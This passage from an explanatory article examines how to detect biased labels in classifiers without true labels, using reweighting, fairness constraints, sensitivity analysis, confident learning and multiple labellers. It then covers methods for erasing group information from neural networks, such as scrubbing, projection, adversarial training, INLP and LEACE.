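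Providers also need to know which group people belong to, which the application forms at St George's did not record. The 2026 regulation allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. Annex III does not list comment moderation, so the Act does not require a company offering a replacement for Perspective to examine its training data, but the company may still use sensitive data to look for bias.

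## What can be known without true labels

Most of the experiments described so far had some substitute for true labels, such as template sentences whose labels nobody would dispute or labels the researchers had flipped themselves. The developer of an ordinary classifier usually has only the raters' labels.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each, and 100 posts from each group are toxic. Raters label all of group A's posts correctly. They also recognise all of group B's toxic posts, but mark 180 of its 900 harmless posts (20%) as toxic. The recorded toxic rate is therefore 10% for group A and 28% for group B.

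Honest raters would have produced the same rates if 280 of group B's posts really were toxic. If raters miss no toxic posts, a true rate t and an error rate e on harmless posts give a recorded rate of

t + e(1 − t).

All four rows of this table give 28%.

| Harmless posts marked toxic | True toxic rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 28% | 0% |

More posts labelled in the same way wouldn't show which row is right.

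Now suppose the errors follow a pattern. All 180 mislabelled posts, and no others, contain a friendly greeting that the raters mistake for an insult. A classifier can then copy the labels perfectly. When tested against labels from the same raters, it appears to make no mistakes in either group, so it gets a perfect score on any group metric based on error rates. But it flags 20% of group B's harmless posts and none of group A's. The developer would notice that it flags group B almost three times as often as group A, but a correct classifier would do the same if 28% of group B's posts were actually harmful.

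The developer needs information from outside the file to choose a row, and some of it can be an assumption. If the developer assumes that the two groups are equally toxic and that group A's labels are right, then t is 10% and e must be 20%. This gives the number of wrong labels but doesn't show which ones are wrong. To correct a classifier, the developer must also assume something about how the errors are distributed, and the theorems on label bias differ mainly in this assumption.

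### Reweighting the examples

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition the developer can name, such as equal rates of positive labels in every group. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their degree of bias allows, with closeness measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities. If the fairness condition is equal rates, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same constant for every example in a group.

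Suppose the classifier can't tell group B's posts apart, so each has a 10% chance of being toxic. The true odds are 1 to 9, and the recorded odds are 28 to 72, which is 3.5 times as high. The developer can correct for this by giving each harmless label 3.5 times the weight of a toxic one. Then 72 harmless labels count as 252, and the toxic share is 28/(28 + 252), or 10%. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on data weighted this way is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a somewhat different mix of examples.

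The developer doesn't know the constant in advance, so the method starts with equal weights and trains a classifier. It then compares the groups' rates of positive predictions, adjusts the weights and retrains, repeating these steps until the rates match.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, the researchers changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy on correctly labelled images was 88.2% with ordinary training, 96.2% with reweighting and 97.9% with the true labels. The improvement from reweighting is large, but the researchers had supplied the method with the fact that 10% of the digits should be 2s, and they had chosen the mislabelled images at random. Other tests used standard fairness datasets, which have only recorded labels. On income data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in predicted rates between groups, while error measured against the recorded labels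 rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. Some of the extra errors may be corrections of biased labels, but they can't be counted without the true labels.

Reweighting can't help with the greeting because every post that contains it is labeled toxic, so there is no harmless label to give more weight.

The assumption about odds also fails for a simpler kind of bias. If raters flip 20% of harmless labels at random, a post that is certainly harmless has a 20% chance of a toxic label. Its true odds of being toxic are zero, so multiplying them by a constant cannot produce that 20%. A constant multiplier does describe selection bias, and Favier and colleagues show that an older reweighting method also assumes one. As they predicted, the method failed to correct flipped labels in experiments on artificial data. It also did worse than expected on selection bias in their own experiments, and they could only guess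 why.

### Adding a fairness constraint

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can sometimes make a classifier more accurate. In their hiring example, half of the applicants in each of two groups look suitable on paper. Of those, 90% really are suitable, compared with 10% of the rest, so the best possible classifier accepts everyone who looks suitable. But a biased manager has recorded 60% of group B's suitable applicants as unsuitable, so only 36% of the group B applicants who look suitable are labeled suitable. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects all of group B, because this gives the fewest errors on the recorded labels.

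The constraint is equal opportunity, which here requires the classifier to accept the same share of the applicants recorded as suitable (the positive cases) in each group. The best classifier satisfies this constraint even on the biased labels. It accepts 90% of group A's suitable applicants, and because the manager's errors were random, it also accepts 90% of the group B applicants who kept their "suitable" label.

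Rejecting all of group B would now mean rejecting all of group A as well. For every 100 applicants who look suitable, rejection removes 64 − 36 = 28 errors on the recorded labels in group B and adds 90 − 10 = 80 in group A. If group A is three times as large, rejecting everyone adds 240 errors for every 28 it removes, so the best classifier makes fewer errors on the recorded labels.

If no applicants are missing from the data, the theorem requires

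(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is group B's share of the data, η the error rate of the best classifier and ν the share of group B's positive labels that the manager flipped. In the example, this is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.28) = 0.53. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the data and η is below a third, the condition holds for any ν below 100%.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and two groups that have the same true rate and are equally hard to judge. It assumes that group A's labels are unbiased, and that the flips go in one direction and do not depend on an applicant's features. The result depends on the choice of constraint too. Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, rules out the best classifier because that classifier accepts many applicants whom the manager wrongly recorded as unsuitable, and each counts as a false positive.

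Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. Favier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for flipped labels, and they seem to be right. Flipping a label doesn't change who applied, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of each group.

For toxicity, the favourable label is "harmless". The classifier that copied the raters' mistake about the greeting makes no errors on the recorded labels, so it accepts every post recorded as harmless in both groups. It therefore already satisfies equal opportunity, and imposing that constraint does not change it.

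### Which data could have come from a fair world

Favier and colleagues ask whether a dataset could have come from a fair world in which raters flipped some labels. They assume that the chance of a flip depends only on a person's group and true label. One of their invented datasets has these positive labels.

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
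| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

The answer depends on what "fair" means. Suppose first that in a fair world men and women have the same overall positive rate. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Random flips would have broken this pattern, so the men's labels must be right and the common rate must be 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so the raters flipped at most a third of the women's positive labels. Undoing those flips would raise the women's rate from 27% to at most 41%, still below 71%, so this kind of label bias can't explain the data.

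Suppose that in a fair world a man and a woman with the same degree have the same chance of a positive label. At each degree, the women's recorded rate of positive labels is two thirds of the men's. Raters would produce this gap by flipping a third of the women's positive labels to negative, so the data are consistent with the assumption.

A good fit doesn't prove bias, because honest raters would have recorded the same labels if women with these degrees really were suitable less often. Even when the data fit, they may not determine the amount of bias. In a second invented dataset, the shared true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. The method also needs exact probabilities, and in a table with only eight or nine women per row, chance could easily create or hide the pattern.

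The test gives the wrong answer in the case of the greeting. Every post with the greeting is labeled toxic, and the classifier can predict all the other labels with certainty too. If we assume that any flips are random, such certainty means that the raters flipped no labels. A developer would therefore conclude that label bias can't explain the difference between the rates of 10% and 28%, even though it explains the whole difference if the groups are equally toxic.

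### How small a bias overturns a verdict

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much bias it would take to change a conclusion, without assuming a particular bias. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Evaluations of COMPAS use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, so they count people who reoffend without being caught as people who did not reoffend.

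In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS program had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Critics replied that the program was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested about equally often. Fogliato and colleagues asked how many uncaught white reoffenders it would take to undermine the claim of calibration. They assumed that everyone who was rearrested had reoffended. They also assumed that no Black reoffenders escaped arrest, which simplifies the mathematics, but their method works without this second assumption.

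In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 600 are not rearrested, and the program had rated 150 of those 600 as high risk, a false positive rate of 25%. Suppose 100 of the 600 did reoffend. The true false positive rate is 10% (50/500) if the program had rated all 100 as high risk, and 30% (150/500) if it had rated them all as low risk. Rearrest records alone can't narrow this range.

On the COMPAS data, 20 uncaught white reoffenders would have been enough to make the program fail a standard test of calibration if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. With a limit on how many could share a score, 30 would have been needed. The AUC for white defendants was 0.69, but if 5% of them were uncaught reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76.

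The analysis can also weaken a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar program from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the program could have been calibrated for actual reoffending.

These are worst-case arrangements of errors, and they may be unlikely. The 20 reoffenders show that the conclusion about COMPAS is fragile, but not that it is wrong. Estimating the likely size of the bias requires other evidence. For drug crimes, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing have little effect on who gets arrested.

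*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other kinds of bias and to 14 standard datasets. They trained a classifier on income data to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed for errors in up to 5% of the labels and for up to 5% of the population missing from the data. In the worst case, the gap between the groups could be as large as the measure allows.

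Added assumptions can narrow the range. If a reoffender's chance of being caught does not depend on their features, the program misses the same share of caught and uncaught reoffenders, so the recorded false negative rate equals the true rate. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption would give a false sense of security.

They found that demographic parity was the least sensitive to bias and measures of predictive parity were the most sensitive. Predictive parity requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group. Demographic parity is robust because it ignores the true outcomes, but this also limits its use. We know that the classifier in the example flags group B 18 percentage points more often, but we can't tell from that figure whether the posts or the raters are responsible.

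### Searching for suspect labels

Other methods are designed to find the individual labels that are wrong. Confident learning flags labels that contradict a classifier's confident predictions. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) adapts it to label bias by treating each group separately.

1. Train a separate classifier for each group, and score every post with a version that did not see that post in training.
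2. In each group, calculate the average score of the posts labelled toxic and the average score of those labelled harmless.
3. Remove posts labelled toxic that score no higher than the harmless average, and posts labelled harmless that score at least as high as the toxic average.

If the averages are 0.7 and 0.2, for example, a post labelled toxic with a score of 0.15 goes.

Li and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial examples. The features that indicated a positive label differed between the groups, and so did the labelling errors. In the minority group, 40% of the positive labels had been changed to negative. Ordinary confident learning, which used one classifier for all groups, mostly learned the majority's pattern. It left a larger share of the minority's positive examples mislabelled than removing examples at random would have. The group-wise version found far more of the errors.

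The group-wise method was also tested on posts about young adults and older people. The suspect labels were answers to a single question, whether a post was hate speech. The reference labels came from more detailed ratings on eight dimensions, such as humiliation and incitement to violence. The group-wise method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, and a similar share of the labels each method removed were wrong. But people supplied both sets of labels, so a prejudice that affected all their answers would not count as an error.

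The method assumes that within a group, the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Suppose group B's 180 errors were scattered over harmless posts that all look alike. Those posts would score about 0.2 whatever their labels, and the truly toxic ones would score near 1. Many of the wrongly labelled posts would then fall below the lower threshold, and the method would find them. If the errors instead all fall on posts containing the greeting, those posts would score near 1, in agreement with their wrong labels, and the method would find none of them. Training a separate classifier for each group could make this worse. If group A used the same greeting and raters labelled it correctly there, a classifier trained on both groups might have learned that it was harmless.

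Strong bias can escape detection, as an audit of image segmentation shows. In segmentation, a model marks which pixels of a picture belong to an object. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* applies confident learning to individual pixels. Models predict the outline in images they did not train on, and the audit counts the pixels where a confident prediction contradicts the human outline. It divides this count by the number of pixels inside at least one of the two outlines, then averages the result within each group. It also records whether the human outlines seem too large or too small.

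The researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with no shrunken outlines, 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half. For men it stayed at about 3%. The audit also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small. When the researchers shrank all the women's outlines, the signal weakened, because the models had learned to predict small outlines for women and their predictions no longer conflicted with the labels.

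Ordinary testing was more misleading. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three quarters, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the recorded outlines, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones.

A high suspected error rate can also arise without annotator bias. On photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed anything. Different annotation habits could explain the gap, but lesions may also be harder to outline on darker skin.

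Influence functions start from a classifier's mistakes and look for the training examples that caused them. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, trained a model on partly wrong labels and collected the test items that it got wrong. For each training example j and each of these test items k, they estimated how much the loss on k would rise if j counted slightly more in training:

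influence of j on k ≈ −∇Lₖ · H⁻¹ · ∇Lⱼ.

Here ∇L is the rate at which the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters, and H gives how those rates change. The influence is positive if training on example j moves the model away from the right answer on example k. Training examples with a high average influence on the mistakes are suspect.

On images of the digits 4 and 9, the researchers relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (about 1,070) and 0.40% of the correct ones (about 40). On chest X-rays, they flipped 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs. The wrong labels again tended to have higher influence scores than the correct ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped much more. The X-ray model was larger, and the researchers calculated H only for its last layer, which may have made the scores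 less reliable.

Both tests flipped labels at random within one class, which makes the errors easier to find than a consistent error. The method also seems to need test labels that are better than the training labels. If the same raters labelled both, a classifier that flags the greeting makes no recorded mistakes, so the method has no errors to trace back. A classifier that correctly called the greeting harmless would be marked wrong, and the search could then identify correct training labels as suspect.

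### Several imperfect labellers

Several labellers who make different mistakes can reveal one another's accuracy. Suppose three of them are each equally accurate on toxic and harmless posts, do better than guessing, and make their mistakes independently. Write a for twice a labeller's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Then for any two labellers,

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = a₁ × a₂.

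If labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of posts, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then the products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and labeller 1 is right 90% of the time. Labellers 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time. This calculation uses no true labels, but it needs at least three labellers, because two would give only one rate of agreement from which to find two unknown accuracies.

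Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, developed a more general method for researchers who label texts with several language models and then use the labels in a statistical analysis. It requires at least three labellers, whose error rates may differ between toxic and harmless posts and from one text to another. The labellers may also share a weakness, such as trouble with long texts, if the measured features of the texts capture it. Apart from such shared weaknesses, their errors must be independent.

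This approach fails when all the labellers share a prejudice. If three models all misclassify the greeting as an insult and make no other errors, they agree on every post. The calculation then gives each model an accuracy of 100% and group B a toxic rate of 28%. Adding dialect or the greeting to the measured features doesn't help, because the models still agree on every post.

Language models may well share such errors, since developers train them on similar text, and almost all the models Törnberg tested rated AAE messages as toxic more often. Egami and Shin recommend choosing models from different families and varying the prompts, which should make errors more independent. With more than three labellers, researchers can check whether the labels are consistent with independent errors. This check could reveal that two models tend to make the same mistakes, but it would not detect an identical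 bias in all the models.

### What a few trusted labels add

A few trusted labels can show whether group B's 280 toxic labels are all correct or 180 of them are wrong. The developer draws ten of the 280 posts at random and gives them to people who understand the greeting. If every label is correct, all ten posts are toxic. If 180 are wrong, the chance of drawing ten toxic posts is about (100/280)¹⁰, or 1 in 30,000. More labels from the original raters could not distinguish the two cases, however many the developer collected.

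Measuring the bias takes more labels than detecting it. If the reviewers checked 100 of the same 280 posts, they would find about 64 wrong labels, with a typical chance error of 5. This implies that about 100 of the 280 posts are truly toxic, give or take 13. The developer would also need to check some of the 720 posts labelled harmless, in case the raters missed abuse. Rarer errors are harder to find. If only 9 of group B's 109 toxic labels were wrong, a check of ten would miss them all about 42% of the time.

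Researchers can also combine a small trusted sample with a large set of cheap labels, using the sample to estimate the error in the cheap labels. Egami and Shin describe several such methods, including prediction-powered inference. These methods need no assumption about the errors in the cheap labels, so they still work when the bias is shared or patterned. But they require the trusted labels to be right, and reviewers who also mistake the greeting for an insult would confirm all 180 errors.

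The researchers must also control how they choose the posts to check, usually by drawing them at random. If they sent reviewers only the posts the classifier is unsure about, which may seem more efficient, the reviewers would never see the greeting in the example, because the classifier is certain that it is toxic.

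## Why a bias spread across a network is hard to find and remove

A few trusted labels can show that a classifier treats a greeting or an identity term unfairly, but not where in the classifier the association is stored. A developer needs to know where it is stored to remove it from a finished model.

In a classifier that only counts words, the developer can look it up. Such a model gives every word a weight and computes

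log-odds of "toxic" = b + Σ (weight of the word × number of times it occurs).

If "gay" has a weight of 2, each occurrence multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A sentence that the classifier would otherwise give a 10% chance of being toxic gets a 45% chance instead. Anyone can read the weight and set it to zero.

A neural network has no single number that sets how much the word "gay" raises the score. BERT, for example, turns each word into a list of 768 numbers and mixes that list with the lists for the surrounding words, layer after layer. The stored numbers that raise the score for "gay" also help to process thousands of other words.

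### A hundred weak signals

Suppose a network has 100 units, and two groups write equally many posts. Each unit's activation follows a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, but the averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The units vary independently. Someone who guesses a post's group from one unit's activation will be right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

Adding up n units multiplies the difference by n, but the random variation grows only by √n. The groups' totals are therefore 0.2√n standard deviations apart, and the best guess is right with probability

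Φ(0.1√n),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Units used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 90 | 83% |
| 100 | 84% |

A developer who inspected the units one by one would find none that looked like an important source of the bias, even though a statistical test on 10,000 posts from each group would confirm that every unit's difference is real (z would be about 14). Switching off ten units lowers the accuracy by about one percentage point. The developer would have to switch off 94 to get it below 60%, which would leave little of the network.

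Real units are neither independent nor equally informative. If they tend to vary together, each adds less to what the others provide, so the total is lower.

### Superposition and redundant cues

Switching off units would also damage other concepts, as in the three-unit network described earlier. The damage is hard to avoid because a network can represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Take two units and three concepts, stored as arrows of length 1 that point in directions 120 degrees apart:

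insult = (1, 0), religion = (−0.5, 0.87), sexuality = (−0.5, −0.87).

To check for a concept, the network multiplies each activation by the matching component of the concept's arrow and adds up the results. If only religion is present, this gives 1 for religion and −0.5 for the other two concepts, so ignoring negative values leaves only religion. The method works well for concepts that rarely occur together, but it fails when all three do, because their arrows cancel. Larger networks can represent many more concepts with little interference, because two random directions in a space as large as BERT's, which has 768 dimensions, are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04.

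Bias is also hard to remove because text usually contains several cues to the same attribute. A biography that says "she" may also mention a husband or a women's college. Removing one cue leaves the others, as with Amazon's recruiting tool. Word-count models have this problem as well as networks.

### Deleting the explicit words

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues measured how much gender information remains in text after the obvious gender words are removed. They collected 397,340 short online biographies by searching for sentences like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". Each biography's first sentence supplied its label, one of 28 occupations, and a classifier had to predict that label from the rest of the biography.

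People mostly write such biographies about themselves, so there is little reason to doubt the occupations. The bias in these classifiers did not come from prejudiced raters, but the study can still show how a classifier stores an association between gender and a label, wherever the association came from.

The word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons and 11.6% of those it correctly identified. In general, the smaller an occupation's share of women, the worse the classifier did at recognising them. For a neural network trained on the same texts, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in true positive rates was 0.82.

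De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", which is known as scrubbing. Accuracy hardly changed and the gaps shrank, but the network's correlation fell only to 0.74. They also trained classifiers to guess gender from scrubbed biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. The network was right 68.2% of the time and the word-count model 65.5%, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The words that best predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother".

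The network trained on scrubbed text gave more weight to "women" than the one trained on the full text. It also gave a lot of weight to "she" when the researchers ran it on unscrubbed biographies, although the word had never appeared in its occupation training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which had already placed "she" near related words.

Scrubbing can fail altogether for toxicity. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used, and also on the biographies. In one version they replaced identity words in the training text with a placeholder. In another they also replaced words that often occur near them, chosen by a form of pointwise mutual information. As a control, they replaced 30% of all words at random. The gap in the table is the root mean square,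 across occupations, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates. The other columns show the false positive rate averaged over identity terms.

| Words replaced in training | Gap, biographies | False positives, template sentences | False positives, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 7.31% | 3.55% |
| Identity words | 0.103 | 7.69% | 3.44% |
| Identity words and their neighbours | 0.088 | 1.81% | 1.69% |
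| Random 30% | 0.110 | 7.72% | 4.87% |

Removing identity words made no real difference on the template sentences. Panda and colleagues suspect that BERT's earlier training is responsible. BERT learned language by predicting hidden words from their context, which ties "gay" to the words around it, so those words can stand in for "gay" when it is removed. Panda and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing identity words did reduce bias in a network that started from random numbers.

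Hiding the neighbouring words too worked much better, but it also removed useful evidence. The neighbours of "gay" included "lesbian" and "homophobia", but also "sucks", "die" and several slurs, which are often signs of real abuse. On real comments, false positives halved but average accuracy across the groups still fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the classifier must have missed more of the toxic comments.

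The templates also make the problem look worse than it is on the site. The untreated classifier flagged practically every harmless template sentence containing "homosexual", but only 8.2% of the harmless real comments containing the word.

### Projecting out a gender direction

Other methods edit the numbers inside the model instead of the text. Researchers usually check the result with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information.

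An early method, published by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, worked on word vectors. They took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", and combined them into one gender direction g of length 1. A word's bias was its component along g, and the method removed that component from every word that is not gendered by definition:

w′ = w − (w · g) g.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the bias remained after the edit, even though this measure put it at exactly zero. They used a standard algorithm to sort the edited vectors of the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words identified the leaning of 4,000 others 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3%.

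A toy example with three numbers per word shows why a bias spread across a network is hard to remove. The first number is the gender component, and the words are "nurse" (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), "receptionist" (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and "engineer" (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero still leaves "nurse" and "receptionist", which share a stereotype, close together and "engineer" far away.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the method mostly hides the bias, and their experiments do show that the information is still there. But "nurse" and "receptionist" may also be close for reasons unrelated to gender, and the study did not test whether a classifier trained for a practical task would treat anyone unfairly. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Fairer Text Classification*, Bolukbasi (2019) trained such a classifier on the occupation data and found that standard debiasing could make it more biased. The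 edited vectors gave the classifier a less noisy signal of gender, presumably because "he" and "she" kept their gender components while the words around them lost theirs. A fairly small adjustment to the method reduced the bias and kept accuracy high.

### Training against an adversary

Instead of choosing a direction by hand, a developer can train the network to hide the information. An encoder h turns a text into activations, and a classifier c uses them for the main task. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same activations. The adversary trains to succeed, while h and c train to minimise

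L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z),

where L is the loss, y the task label and λ the weight given to hiding z. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used adversarial training to try to remove information about race, estimated from dialect, from a network that predicted emoji sentiment from tweets. Without an adversary, a probe recovered race from the activations 64.5% of the time. With one, the adversary's own accuracy fell to 49.0%, so the information appeared to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its activations. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in training. When the network's task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentions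 another user, the new classifier recovered race 63.1% of the time.

A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. It can keep changing how it encodes the information without removing it, and once the encoder is fixed, a new classifier can learn to recover that information. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

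### Repeated projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) went back to projection but learned the directions from data. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

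After 35 rounds of removing gender information from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender leaning had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network's accuracy was still 85.0%.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. This gives reason to doubt Ravfogel and colleagues' claim that gender is spread over "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

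The hundred units show how both results can be true. The group difference involves every unit but lies along a single direction, in which all 100 activations rise together. Removing exactly that direction would remove the whole difference. A classifier trained on limited data will find a slightly different direction. If it is off by 26 degrees, the group can still be guessed correctly 67% of the time after that direction is removed, and INLP needs another round. The number of rounds therefore depends as much on how accurately the method finds the direction as on how the network stores gender.

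INLP's practical benefit was also modest in the study by Panda and colleagues, where it reduced the gap on the biographies from 0.145 to 0.113, no better than replacing random words did.

### LEACE and its exact guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear classifier can learn nothing about group membership from a network's activations if and only if the average activations are the same for every group.

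One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average point. For the usual convex loss functions, predicting that average output for everyone in the group gives a loss no higher than the varied predictions do. If all groups share the same average point, a linear predictor can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same answer.

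Among all the linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, it amounts to

x′ = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where μ is the overall average and Σ describes how the activations vary together. In the example with 100 units, this means working out how far the units are above or below their usual levels on average, and subtracting that amount from each. No classifier of any kind could then tell the groups apart, and each unit would keep 99% of its ordinary variance. Switching off 94 units achieved less.

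The example is an unusually easy case because the two groups have bell curves of the same shape. In general, the guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose a unit is always 0 for one group, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for the other. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the unit unchanged, but a nonlinear classifier would identify the group every time by checking whether the unit is far from 0.

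On the biographies, LEACE cut the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose back to 0.158.

That rebound seems odd because the retrained classifier was also linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem that may explain it. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and for men the shares are reversed. Suppose also that a score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2, so the score can be used to predict gender. An edit could equalize these averages by lowering women's scores by 0.3 and raising men's by 0.3. Both genders would then average 0.5, but female nurses would average 0.7 and male nurses 1.3, so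 a classifier that uses the score to identify nurses would treat them differently.

There is no way around this as long as gender and occupation are linked. If the average score is m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons in both genders, and π is the share of nurses in each gender, the difference between women and men is

(π_women − π_men)(m₁ − m₀).

It is zero only if the link disappears or the score no longer separates nurses from surgeons.

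He and colleagues therefore propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label and keeps whatever the label itself implies about the group. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, not on text, so it is still a guess that the theorem explains the results on the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the problem earlier, and in their classification experiments they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single occupation.

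### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

In July 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger still described protection against nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that the best earlier methods still let nonlinear classifiers recover gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, brought recovery down to about chance. In many small steps, it reduces a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only when the activations and the attribute are fully independent.

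Obliviator greatly reduced the accuracy of predicting occupation from BERT's activations for the biographies. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports an accuracy of 56% after erasure, or 61% if Obliviator could use the occupation labels. The paper's own method kept occupation accuracy at about 74%, with gender recovery at about 56%, which is close to chance for this data. It trains an encoder to compress the activations and a decoder to rebuild them. The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the compressed version does not have to contain it, and training penalizes gender information in the compressed version.

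Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is independent of gender, the method has removed gender and nothing else. Training may not fully meet those conditions. They also assume that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which is false of these biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men. Because occupation gives some information about gender, activations that contain no information about gender cannot identify every occupation correctly. Some loss of accuracy is therefore unavoidable, though a better method can reduce it.

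Akbari and colleagues report that the loss was smaller with activations from newer language models, which seem to represent gender and occupation more separately. The loss was larger when they fitted the method on a sample in which dialect and sentiment were strongly linked, as they would be in many real datasets.

All these results depend on the classifiers the researchers tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can preserve the useful information and also stop every possible nonlinear classifier from recovering the targeted information, because a network could store it in something like a cipher. A toxicity classifier probably doesn't do this, but the adversary that scored 49.0% is a reason not to trust one failed attempt at recovery. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore reports two further checks,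 a nonlinear probe and separate linear probes within each task class.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

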